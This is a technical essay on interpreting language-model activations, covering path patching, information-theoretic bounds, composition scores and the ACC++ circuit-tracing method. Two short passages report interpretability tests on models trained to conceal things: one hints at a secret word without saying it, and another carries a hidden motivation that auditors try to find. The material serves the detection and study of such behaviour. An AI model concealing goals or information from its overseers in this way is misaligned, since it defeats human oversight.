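The researcher chooses the tolerance, and a different choice gives a different reading of the same activation. Huang and colleagues show this with three examples.

| Activation | Small tolerance | Larger | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, five "m"s | count of 5, letter "m" or "t", rough length | count of 5, rough length | – |
| Addition, 550 + 737 | 5 then 7 in the hundreds place | 5 and 7 in either order | a 5 in the hundreds place |
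| Addition, 920 + 878 | hundreds digits 9 and 8, tens digits 2 and 7 | hundreds digits 9 and 8, tens digits that add up to 9 | hundreds digits that add up to about 17, tens digits to about 9 |

They argue that these readings differ only in how much detail they leave out. That is true of any single activation, since a larger tolerance only adds inputs. They say they choose the tolerance by looking at how the distances are distributed and picking a value that summarises the distribution, then adjust it if the resulting account of the model makes no sense.

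But whether a detail is negligible depends on the components that come later, as the counting model shows. Before the first MLP block, the activations for strings with three and four "g"s were within 0.1 of each other, so at the usual tolerance they appear to encode only an approximate count. The MLP block then separates them, using a difference that the tolerance ignores, and the model would count badly if it did not. In the addition model, by contrast, small differences at the plus sign had no effect. The size of a difference is therefore not enough to tell whether the model uses it.

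The distance has the same weakness because it treats all directions in the residual stream equally, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge. A later component may respond strongly to a change in one direction and not at all to a larger change in another. For GPT-2 small, they needed a tolerance of 0.4 with the distance used in the addition task to get the readings that cosine distance gave at 0.1.

An activation can also contain information that the model doesn't use. Huang and colleagues caution that their diagrams of the addition model show what they found in each activation, not what the model does with it. The patching experiments change a particular pair of digits and measure the answer, so they show that the model uses something about those digits. But in many of the swaps the digits, their sum and the carry all change together, so those swaps can't show which of them the model uses.

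### Decoding activations into words

An older way to read an activation is to multiply it by the unembedding matrix and see which tokens it promotes or suppresses. This works for name mover 9.9. Across 1,000 sentences, Huang and colleagues found that the recipient's name was the most strongly promoted name 98.8 percent of the time. For S-inhibition head 8.10, which carries the giver's name, that name was the most strongly suppressed one in only 7.5 percent of sentences. For four heads earlier in the circuit, the name never appeared among the 30 most promoted or suppressed tokens. Other heads use the output of these heads, and it need not resemble any word in the vocabulary.

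Newer methods train language models to describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models, called oracles, to answer questions about activations included earlier in the prompt, such as whether the text that produced them is positive. They added each activation to the oracle's residual stream at a placeholder token. The roughly one million training examples included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classification, and predicting the text just before or after the activations. In one test, the oracle was given activations from a model that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

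An oracle might work by reconstructing the prompt from the activation and then answering the question from the prompt. To test this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The oracles for open models answered correctly about 14 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for untrained ones, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 percent. So the oracles extract some information that is not in the prompt.

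The objection still matters for abstraction. An oracle that can recover a string's letters from an activation could count them itself and output "three", even if the model had not yet counted anything. The answer would be correct, but it would not show that the activation groups strings by their count. A set of samples would show whether it does, because the letters and their order would either vary within the tolerance or stay fixed. Karvonen and colleagues also report that the oracles often guess wrong, do not express uncertainty, and give answers that reveal nothing about the mechanism.

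*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that checks a text description of an activation by reconstructing the activation from it. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a text $t$, a second model turns the text back into an activation $\hat h(t)$, and training reduces the average of $\lVert h - \hat h(t) \rVert^2$. This objective does not require anyone to supply correct descriptions. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model. The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with the descriptions and less than 3 percent of the time without them.

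Huang and colleagues also compare activations, but they obtain the second activation by running a proposed input through the original model. In the autoencoder, it comes from another trained network, which may learn to rebuild the activation from a false description. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the descriptions therefore make false claims about the input, at a rate that does not fall with training. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description attributes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that does not contain it. Anyone can check such details against the text, but claims about the model's internal reasoning are harder to verify, so Anthropic looks for themes that recur across descriptions and seeks confirmation from other methods.

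A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that the description includes what a particular component uses. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an autoencoder explained 70 percent of the variance in a Qwen model's activations. The other 30 percent could easily contain a small difference like the one the MLP block in the counting model depends on.

In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether reports about activations depend on the activations. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to state how active one of its own neurons was at a given token. On ordinary text, the reports correlated closely with the true values. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the neuron's value during the run, the reports for neurons in late layers did not follow the new value, except at the last token of the text. The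 model had evidently inferred the values from other signals that correlate with them. Adding replaced values to the training largely fixed this and improved the reports on text unlike the training data. An external decoder receives the activation itself, so it has less opportunity to rely on such signals. Researchers can still apply the same test to it by altering the activation in a known way and checking that the description changes to match.

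## Why connections limit the information passed on only from above

Researchers use decoders and written descriptions to try to find out what an activation contains. Huang and colleagues argue that path patching alone cannot show this, because the paths into a component give only an upper bound on the information it passes on.

1. In a trained model, an activation is a function of the tokens that have a path to it.
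2. If two inputs differ only in other tokens, the activation is the same for both, so it cannot distinguish them.
3. A function can also give the same value for different inputs, so two inputs that differ in the connected tokens may produce the same activation too.

The connected tokens therefore set an upper limit on what an activation can distinguish, but it may distinguish far less. In the counting model, a path runs from the earlier occurrences of a letter through both heads to the colon, but it could carry the letter, its positions or only the count.

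Huang and colleagues also claim that when a receiver reads a sender that has itself read several sources, the edges do not show which information the sender passes on. Suppose a sender combines a name from one position with a verb from another. The receiver might respond to the name, to the verb, to both, or only to whether the two belong together, and the edges would be the same in every case.

The full paths of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues narrow down the information passed on more than single edges do. A researcher can patch the path from the name through the sender to the receiver without patching the verb's path. If only the name's path has an effect, the receiver depends on something that came from the name, but that could still be the name's spelling, gender or position.

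### The ceiling in bits

Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, gives the ceiling a unit. The entropy of a variable $X$ measures how uncertain its value is:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x) \log_2 p(x).$$

For $n$ equally likely values this is $\log_2 n$ bits, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about $X$ that remains once $Z$ is known. The mutual information between the two is the reduction:

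$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z).$$

If a model computes an activation $Z$ from an input $X$ without any randomness, the mutual information $I(X;Z)$ equals the entropy $H(Z)$. The mutual information is zero if the activation never changes and $H(X)$ if every input gives a different activation. The same connections allow both extremes and values between them.

The data processing inequality states the ceiling in general form. For any variable $T$ and any function $f$,

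$$I(T; f(X)) \le I(T; X).$$

Computing on $X$ cannot add information about $T$. So if $X$ is the set of tokens with a path to an activation, the activation has at most as much information about any property $T$ of the input as those tokens have.

This version also covers inputs whose tokens depend on one another. In the counting task, the letter after the bar always also appears before it. A component with a path only from the final "v" therefore has some information about the rest of the string, namely that it contains a "v", which is true of only 3 in 26 strings overall.

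The bit counts in the table are calculated from the design of the counting task, assuming that all the possibilities in a row are equally likely. Huang and colleagues did not measure them.

| What the path might carry | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Which letter to count | 26 | 4.70 |
| How often it occurs | 9 | 3.17 |
| Where it occurs, for 5 occurrences among 15 places | 3,003 | 11.55 |

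The model needs only the count to answer. A head that passed on the positions would let a later component work out the count, but it would use more than three times as many bits as a head that passed on only the count. A head that passed on the letter and the count would use 7.87 bits.

The upper limit is much higher, at 32.5 bits, because there are about 5.9 billion possible inputs among strings in which three letters occur five times each.

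### Which ceilings are safe

An upper limit calculated from the full architecture is always valid. A limit calculated from only the edges that an experiment found is lower, but it doesn't hold if the search missed an edge. Searches do miss edges whose effects are small or redundant, or cancel out.

The valid upper limit on the information passed on is often too high to be useful. In the counting model, the colon comes after all the other input tokens, so there is a path from every one of them to its activations, and the limit is the entire input. The width of the connection doesn't lower this limit, because a vector of 64 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 1,024 bits, about thirty times what the input strings contain. A tighter limit would be more informative but may be wrong.

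Attention maps give a third kind of upper limit on the information passed on, but it is unreliable. The attention weights add up to one, so a token that scores low leaves more weight for the others, and the head's output then depends on that low score. This is how the head in the addition model could attend to an 8 and still pass on that the other tens digit was at least 4.

That fact narrows ten possible digits to six, which provides $\log_2(10/6) = 0.74$ bits of information if the digits are equally likely. The information arrived through the key of the token that received almost no attention. The model's full graph has an edge for keys, so an upper bound that includes all query, key and value edges covers this information.

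### An effect without shared information

A path can have a large effect on the output without putting any information about the sender into it. The exclusive-or function, XOR, is an example. Its output is 1 if its two input bits differ and 0 if they are the same.

Let $Y = A \text{ XOR } C$, where $C$ is a fair coin independent of $A$. Patching $A$ with its opposite value always flips $Y$. But whatever $A$ is, $Y$ is 1 half the time, so $I(A;Y) = 0$. Someone who knows both $Y$ and $C$ can recover $A$ exactly, so $I(A;Y \mid C)$ equals the entropy of $A$, which is 1 bit if $A$ is also a fair coin.

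The indirect-object task contains such a case. Suppose Mary and John are equally likely to come first in the opening clause and equally likely to be the giver. The answer is the name that is not the giver's. The giver's position alone gives no information about whether that name is "Mary" or "John", but together with the order of the names it determines the answer. S-inhibition head 7.3 seems to pass on this position and not the name. If so, its output shares no information with the correct name across a balanced set of sentences, although changing the position it signals would change the answer.

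XOR is consistent with the upper limit, because zero bits cannot exceed it. But XOR shows that we cannot infer an amount of information about the output from the existence of an effect. It also shows that the amounts for single edges need not sum to the joint amount. With fair coins, $A$ and $C$ each share zero bits with $Y$, but jointly they share one. Each of the five identical voters discussed earlier shares one bit with the outcome if "Mary" and "John" are equally likely, but all five together also share only one.

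### When the activation keeps everything

In the ceiling argument, an activation distinguishes two inputs if it differs between them at all. If no two inputs produce the same vector, the activation has all the information in its input, and every component reaches its ceiling. This is formally correct, but it would mean that the second head in the counting model drops nothing, even though later components may be unable to use the tiny differences that remain.

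Huang and colleagues avoid this by ignoring differences below a tolerance. In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) instead limit what the observer can compute. They start with the example of encrypted messages. An eavesdropper with unlimited computing power could decrypt the messages, so by Shannon's definition they contain as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but they contain almost none for anyone with realistic resources.

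In their definition, a family $\mathcal{V}$ contains the prediction rules that the observer may use. Each rule $f$ turns an observation $x$ into a probability for every possible value of $Y$, and it also has a prediction $f[\varnothing]$ for when there is no observation. The usable information is the improvement that the observation makes possible:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\right] - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right].$$

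Each term is the lowest average penalty the observer can achieve, where the penalty is large if the observer gave the true value a low probability. Xu and colleagues also require that the observer always be able to ignore the observation, so usable information is never negative. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible rule, the formula reduces to Shannon's mutual information.

XOR shows how usable information differs from Shannon's mutual information. Suppose the observer sees both bits, $A$ and $C$, but can only take a weighted sum of them and convert it into a probability. If the bits are fair and independent, no choice of weights beats always predicting 50 percent, so the usable information about $Y$ is zero. If an MLP block first computes $A \text{ XOR } C$, the same observer can read $Y$ directly, and the usable information is one bit. Shannon's mutual information is one bit both before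 and after the MLP block.

Usable information therefore does not obey the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which applies the measure to datasets, adds that processing creates no new information in Shannon's sense and only makes existing information easier to use. The first MLP block in the counting model is probably an example, since it sharpened the count but cannot have added information about the count that its input lacked.

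The ceiling holds for information measured in Shannon's bits, but a real-valued activation may reach it even when later components can't use the information. Usable bits are closer to what matters for the model, but the ceiling doesn't hold for them, because a component can pass on more usable information about a property than its inputs contained. The amount of usable information also depends on the choice of $\mathcal{V}$. For a path, the relevant observer is the receiving component, so a researcher who trains a separate network to predict a property from an activation is measuring what a different observer can use.

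Usable information is easier to estimate than Shannon's mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues prove an error bound for usable information that typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples, provided the family of rules is not too complex. One popular estimator of mutual information cannot give a value above the logarithm of its batch size. With batches of 512 examples, its limit is 9 bits, which is less than the 11.55 bits that the positions of five letters can take up.

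### What a positive effect adds

A positive result from path patching also gives a lower bound on the information passed on. If patching a path changes the output, the sender must behave differently on the reference and counterfactual inputs, and the receiver must respond to the difference, so the path passes on at least one distinction between inputs.

A path that carries only one distinction can pass on very little information. Suppose a head registers only whether the letter to be counted is "v". Replacing its output on a string about "v" with its output on a string about "g" may have a large effect. But over the whole task, the head passes on only 0.24 of the 4.70 bits about the letter, because the receiver gets the same output for the other 25 letters. To show directly that a path distinguishes all nine counts, a researcher would have to test 36 pairs of counts. There are 325 pairs for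 the letters, and about 4.5 million for the possible sets of positions of five letters among fifteen.

The distinction also gets through in a run that mixes two inputs, and it may not get through in ordinary use. If $C$ in the XOR example is always a copy of $A$, then $Y$ is always 0. Patching $A$ alone makes $Y$ equal to 1, a value that the system never produces otherwise. The path has an effect, but in normal operation $Y$ carries no information about the input.

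### Why effect size is not a number of bits

A component with a larger effect does not necessarily pass on more information, because the effect also depends on later weights. Suppose one head passes on only whether the count is at least 5, which is 0.99 bits, and another passes on the exact count, which is 3.17 bits. If later weights multiply the first head's output by ten, patching it can change the logits far more than patching the second. Halving those weights halves the effect on the logits but leaves the information in the head's output unchanged.

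The Kullback-Leibler divergence caused by patching a path can be much larger than the amount of information the path carries, even though both are measured in bits when the logarithm has base two. Suppose a path carries one fair bit, and the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.999 when the bit is 1 and 0.001 when it is 0, with "John" receiving the rest. Patching in the opposite bit gives a divergence of 9.94 bits, but the mutual information between the bit and a name drawn from the model's prediction is only 0.99 bits.

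The two numbers differ because the patch compares the prediction for one value of the bit with the prediction for the other, while mutual information compares each prediction with the average over both values, which is 50 percent for each name. The patch's effect can grow without limit as the model becomes more confident, but the mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the bit.

### Measures of causal information flow

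Several researchers have tried to combine an intervention with a measure in bits. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, picture each causal arrow as a wire between two devices. They cut the wire and feed the open end with a random value, drawn independently from the sender's usual distribution. The strength of the arrow is the divergence between the system's behaviour before and after the cut. For an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, where $Z$ stands for the other inputs to $Y$, it is

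$$\mathfrak{C}_{X \to Y} = \sum_{x,y,z} P(x,y,z) \log \frac{P(y \mid x,z)}{\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x',z)\, P(x')}.$$

This is close to path patching with a randomly chosen counterfactual input, but the order of the averaging differs. A researcher who patches usually compares the original output with one patched output at a time and then averages the divergences. Janzing and colleagues first average the outputs over all replacement values and then compute the divergence from that average. In the example with the confident model, patching with randomly drawn bits gives an average divergence of 4.97 bits, while the strength of the arrow is 0.99 bits.

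If $X$ is independent of the other inputs $Z$, the strength equals the conditional mutual information $I(X;Y \mid Z)$. Otherwise the strength can be larger. For example, when $X$ is nearly a copy of $Z$, $X$ adds almost no information once $Z$ is known, so the conditional mutual information is near zero even if $Y$ depends heavily on $X$.

Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, go further and randomise all the inputs. Effective information is the mutual information between an input and the output when every input takes each of its values equally often and independently of the rest. It depends only on the mechanism, not on which inputs usually occur. The table applies these measures to three small examples in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and $A$ is the input whose edge is under study.

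| Measure for the edge from $A$ | XOR, independent inputs | XOR, second input copies $A$ | Majority of five identical voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching in the opposite value | output flips | output flips | none |
| Mutual information with the output | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The same, given the other inputs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal strength | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective information | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

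Causal strength agrees with patching in all three cases and, like patching, fails to detect a single redundant voter. Janzing and colleagues discuss the same problem for an error-correcting code that sends several copies of one bit. Cutting fewer than half the links has no effect, but all the links together have a strength of 1 bit.

When several arrows are cut, Janzing and colleagues feed each open end its own independent value, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give all the patched paths the same counterfactual input. In the XOR example with copied inputs, cutting both arrows and feeding the same random bit into both open ends would leave the output at 0, so the two arrows would seem to have no joint effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues accept that result, but Janzing and colleagues reject it because they want any set of arrows with zero strength to contain only arrows with zero strength.

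Causal strength does not measure content, even when it is expressed in bits. If one node sends the same fair bit to twelve others and each copies it, the arrows have a joint strength of 12 bits, although there is only one bit of information. For real-valued variables that determine one another exactly, the strength can be infinite. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) notes that later researchers extended the measure to whole paths, and that its inventors did not intend it to divide an outcome into contributions from its causes.

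Effective information has a different drawback because it is measured under random inputs. The five voters then disagree most of the time, which never happens in the system itself, so each gets 0.10 bits. Yang and colleagues subtract the individual amounts from the joint amount and call the remainder synergy. The synergy is 0.48 bits for the five voters and the full 1 bit for XOR.

None of these measures shows what the information is about. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover start from this limitation in *Information Flow in Computational Systems* (2019). They distinguish one brain area's influence on another from the flow of information about a particular message between them, and they define only the second.

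Their simplest example is a network that hides a message bit $M$ by combining it with a random bit $R$. One edge carries $M \text{ XOR } R$, another carries $R$, and the node that receives both recovers $M$. Neither edge alone shares any information with $M$, so a definition based on mutual information would have the message disappear from the network and then reappear. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that an edge $E$ carries information about $M$ if, for some set $S$ of other edges at the same time step (which may be empty),

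$$I(M; E \mid S) > 0.$$

They prove that whenever a node's output depends on the message, an unbroken path of such edges leads from the input to that node. But the definition only determines whether information flows, not how much.

It also counts the edge that carries $R$, even though the network generated $R$ without using the message. Venkatesh and colleagues accept this because the two edges are statistically identical to anyone who only observes them. An experimenter who can intervene can tell them apart. If the counterfactual input changes $M$ and keeps $R$, patching the edge that carries $R$ has no effect, while patching the one that carries $M \text{ XOR } R$ changes the recovered message.

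## Which part of an upstream output a downstream component reads

Suppose a head in a counting model writes two numbers to the residual stream, one for how often a letter occurs and one for which letter it is. It writes (3, 7) on the reference input and (5, 9) on the counterfactual input. One later component reads only the count, and another reads only the letter. Patching the edge to the first component changes the count it reads from 3 to 5, and patching the edge to the second changes the letter it reads from 7 to 9. If both components affect the answer with equal weight, path patching gives the two edges the same score, although one carries the count and the other carries the letter.

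| What the receiver responds to | Reference (3, 7) | Counterfactual (5, 9) | Change | Counterfactual (5, 7) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the count | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| the letter | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| the average of the two | 5 | 7 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| the letter minus the count | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

A receiver that averages the two numbers also gets the same score. One that subtracts the count from the letter's number scores zero, even though it responds to both. The second counterfactual, which changes only the count, distinguishes all four receivers. But to construct it, a researcher must already suspect that the output has these two parts.

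Three questions are separate: what a sender's output contains, which part of it a receiver responds to, and whether that response affects the model's answer. Huang and colleagues' samples address the first. Path patching addresses the last, but it replaces everything the sender passes along the edge, so it does not show which part made the difference. An output can also contain information that does not affect the answer. For example, the sender may write the letter where no later component responds to it, or a head may respond to the count only by shifting its attention between two tokens from which it would copy the same thing.

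### Composition scores

A receiver's weights partly show what it responds to. In GPT-2 small, they limit each input of an attention head to 64 dimensions of the residual stream. Many features can still fit into 64 dimensions, so narrowing them down requires comparing what the receiver can read with what a particular sender can write.

Elhage and colleagues proposed a composition score for this:

$$\text{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_R W_S \rVert_F}{\lVert W_R \rVert_F \, \lVert W_S \rVert_F}.$$

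Here $W_S$ is the sender's OV matrix, which determines what the sender writes, and $W_R$ is the matrix through which the receiver reads. For value composition $W_R$ is the receiver's own OV matrix, for key composition its QK matrix, and for query composition the transpose of its QK matrix. The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero if $W_R$ maps every direction in which the sender can write to zero.

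The score is useful in very small models, but *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) found it too noisy in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads that Wang and colleagues had linked by path patching did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

A score for two whole heads can miss a single direction they share, as a calculation with idealised heads shows. Suppose each head reads or writes in 64 equally strong directions of a 768-dimensional stream. If the two sets of directions are unrelated, chance overlaps give a score of about 0.036. If one of the sender's directions exactly matches one of the receiver's, the score rises only to about 0.039, an increase that ordinary differences between heads can easily hide. Scoring the matching direction by itself gives 0.125, compared with 0.036 for an unrelated direction.

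### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is a way to find such directions. It writes any matrix as a sum,

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top},$$

in which the vectors $u_k$ all have length one and are at right angles to one another, and so are the vectors $v_k$. For an OV matrix, the term $k$ measures how much of the stream lies along $v_k$, multiplies this by the strength $\sigma_k$, and writes the result along $u_k$. Each term has rank one, which means that its output always lies on a single line. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms.

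Merullo and colleagues scored each term of a sender separately against the whole matrix of the receiver. They number the terms from zero in order of strength, so 8.6.2 is the third strongest term of S-inhibition head 8.6. Its score with the QK matrix of name mover 9.9 was 5 standard deviations above the average for the head's 64 terms. Each of the other S-inhibition heads also has one dominant term. Duplicate-token head 3.0 has two, and both score high for value composition with S-inhibition head 7.9. On long sequences of random tokens, the values along the directions of these two terms separated repeated tokens from new ones fairly well.

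High composition scores show only that the weights fit together. To test whether 9.9 responds to these terms, Merullo and colleagues deleted one term at a time from the S-inhibition heads and measured an inhibition score, defined as 9.9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the term with the highest composition score generally lowered the inhibition score by 7 to 14 percent, but deleting head 7.3's term had little effect.

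The terms that matter to head 9.9 differ from the ones the S-inhibition heads write most strongly. When Merullo and colleagues kept only each S-inhibition head's best-matching term, the inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they instead kept only each head's strongest term, it fell to 0.04. Choosing directions by how strongly the heads write them would therefore have picked the wrong ones.

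### What the signal represents

A term writes along a single line, so researchers can set its output to any point on that line and observe the receiver. Merullo and colleagues replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction in which term 8.10.1 writes. They used 200 sentences, half with the recipient's name first and half with the giver's.

Lowering the multiple of the inserted vector made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, whether that was "John" or "Mary". Raising it had the opposite effect. The signal therefore determines which position 9.9 attends to less, whatever name is there. The vector came from the weights, so it contained nothing about the names in the sentence. Random heads and other terms did not have this effect.

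Merullo and colleagues also patched these directions between pairs of nearly identical sentences to measure the effect on the answer. The logit difference fell by 97.5 percent, leaving the model almost undecided on average, but the answer switched to the other name in only 35 percent of cases.

The same directions also matter when there are more than two candidates. In another task from Merullo and colleagues, the prompt lists several objects to buy, then names all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. Varying one term moved head 9.9's attention only between the first and last objects. Varying three terms from different directions together could move it to any object in the list. Each position had its own region in the three-dimensional space, though the regions began to break up at around nine or ten objects. When they set the three terms to a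 point in the region for the correct position, accuracy on lists of three objects rose from 64 to 86 percent. This is good evidence that the signal encodes a position, because the same setting works whatever object is there.

The method failed in a test of key composition. Path patching had shown that previous-token head 4.11 affects the keys of induction head 5.5, but none of the terms of 4.11 stood out. The absence of a dominant term is therefore not evidence that two heads are unconnected. No term may have stood out because an induction head has to match whichever of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary came before. That signal would probably need many directions, whereas one is enough to distinguish the first name from the second.

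A term can also score highly but have little effect. Of the terms that Merullo and colleagues scored against head 9.9, the highest was 8.3.0, which comes from a head outside the indirect-object circuit. Deleting it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01. On other text, head 8.3 attends to nouns that suit the current verb. After "I am reading the", it gave about 35 percent of its attention to an earlier noun that fit, such as "book", and about 5 percent to one that did not. The weights allow head 9.9 to respond strongly to head 8.3, but this connection makes almost no difference on sentences about Mary and John.

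### Which directions a head uses on one prompt

To find out what a receiver responds to on a given prompt, one has to include the activations. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, applied the SVD to the receiver's QK matrix. Up to a fixed scaling, the attention score between positions $i$ and $j$ then becomes a sum of 64 terms:

$$x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{k=1}^{64} (x_i^{\top} u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k^{\top} x_j).$$

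A term is large only if the current position's vector has a nonzero projection onto $u_k$ and the other position's vector has one onto the paired direction $v_k$. On the indirect-object task, a few terms usually account for nearly all of the score. Franco and Crovella treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise. If the terms were 6, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four would sum to −1, so only the first two would count as signal. Their sum is 10, close to the full score of 9. In GPT-2 small, this rule usually leaves 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three.

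This step lets us measure how much each sender writes along the few directions that produced the score. Otherwise, it is hard to tell which senders matter, because most earlier heads write at least a little into the query or key subspace of every later head. Franco and Crovella also found that the relevant directions change with the input, so a list made from the weights alone can be wrong for a particular prompt.

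The approach assumes that singular vectors correspond to features, which no general theorem guarantees. Singular vectors are always at right angles to one another, but features need not be. The decomposition is also not unique if a receiver reads the count and the letter equally strongly. It can return either the count and the letter as two directions or their sum and difference, and both pairs describe the matrix exactly. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) presents theorems on when the correspondence holds for features that the model represents as directions and adds together. Predictions based on the correspondence also held in GPT-2 and Pythia. This makes the assumption more plausible, but a researcher still has to check what a given direction represents.

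### From attention scores to a circuit

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) turned the idea into a circuit-tracing method called ACC. For a head that attends from one token to another, they look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that removing what those components wrote to that subspace would stop the head from attending to the second token.

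The softmax makes this difficult, because the attention on one token depends on the scores of all the others. As Franco and Crovella explain in the poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, ACC replaces the softmax with a linear measure, the score of the attended token minus the average score of the rest. This measure is easy to divide among components, but it can mislead. If the attended token scores 6 and its two competitors both score 2, it receives 96 percent of the attention. If the competitors score 6 and −2 instead, it receives only 50 percent. The linear measure is 4 in both cases.

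*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced an improved version, ACC++, which works with the softmax itself. It uses the following steps to explain why a head attends from a destination token (which supplies the query) to a source token (which supplies the key).

1. Run the prompt once and choose a head and a pair of tokens with high attention between them.
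2. Split the residual stream at the destination into the outputs of all earlier components, including the embedding and the MLP blocks.
3. Project each of these outputs onto each of the head's 64 query directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal. For a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, there are about 7,500.
4. Estimate how much each candidate contributes to the attention weight, then remove candidates in order, largest first, until the weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals.

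The same procedure finds signals on the source side, using the key directions. It removes what a component wrote along a direction at every token the head could attend to, because these tokens compete for attention. To build a circuit, ACC++ starts with the components that directly affect the logits and explains their attention. It then explains the attention of the heads that wrote the signals, and repeats this until no such heads remain.

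The estimate in step 4 uses integrated gradients. If $C_{ij}$ is the amount that candidate $i$ adds to the score of token $j$, and $s$ is the attended token, then

$$\text{IG}_i = \int_0^1 p_s(t)\Big(C_{is} - \sum_j C_{ij}\,p_j(t)\Big)\,dt,$$

where $p_j(t)$ is the attention on token $j$ when all scores are multiplied by $t$. At $t = 0$ the head attends evenly to all tokens, and at $t = 1$ it attends as it does on the prompt. A candidate that adds the same amount to every token's score gets zero, which is right, because it leaves the attention unchanged.

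The threshold depends on how many tokens the head can attend to. For the indirect-object task, Franco and colleagues set it to 2.5 times the weight that each token would get if the head attended evenly. At the fourteenth token of a prompt, the threshold is 18 percent. They chose the multiple by looking at the distribution of attention weights and say there is still no principled rule for choosing it. A lower threshold gives larger circuits.

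ACC++ also handles rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use. These embeddings rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on the token's position, so a head seems to need a different QK matrix for every distance between tokens. Merullo and colleagues gave this as a reason they could not calculate query and key composition scores for such models. Franco and colleagues instead apply an equivalent rotation to the token vectors, which leaves one matrix per head.

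### How small the circuits are and how readable the signals

The table shows the average circuit for a single prompt in the indirect-object task and the share of ACC++ signals that Franco and colleagues classed as interpretable.

| Model | Nodes, ACC | Nodes, ACC++ | Edges, ACC | Edges, ACC++ | Interpretable signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 | 50% |
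| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 | 31% |

Most signals used a single direction. The circuits agreed with earlier reference circuits about as well as ACC's circuits did. Removing signals changed the models' task performance much more than removing random ones did, while the direction of the residual stream stayed almost the same.

A small circuit from ACC++ may be incomplete, because the method stops once attention falls below the threshold. It finds a set of signals whose joint removal stops the head from attending. If five equal signals support the attention and removing three is enough, ACC++ reports three and omits the other two, which contribute just as much. Path patching had a similar problem with the five identical voters.

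To interpret a signal, Franco and colleagues searched 10,000 documents for the pairs of tokens that activate it most strongly. A language model wrote a short description from these examples, and a language model judged whether the description applied to each of a mix of strong and random examples. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strong examples than for the random ones, after a correction for testing thousands of signals.

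This is a low bar. Franco and colleagues say the test is meant to separate signals from noise and does not fully measure the quality of a description. The judge's median accuracy was 70 percent for GPT-2 small, 65 percent for Pythia and 60 percent for Gemma-2, while guessing on an even mixture would give 50 percent. For comparison, they cite 76 percent for features from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained dictionaries of features. In Gemma-2, the largest of the three models, more than two thirds of the signals failed even this test.

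### The same heads with different signals

Once the signals are identified, we can check whether an edge carries the same signal on different prompts. Franco and colleagues traced circuits for sentences with the recipient's name first and sentences with it second, then compared the circuits by their edges and the directions used on each edge. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for each order of names. Pythia's circuits grouped instead by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then".

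Name mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small belongs to both groups but receives different signals in each. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads write a signal at "Kelly" that is automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the matching signal at "to", so 9.9 attends to "Kelly". When the recipient is named first, this description no longer fits the right name, and the signals into 9.9 have vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in structures that repeat or mirror an earlier element.

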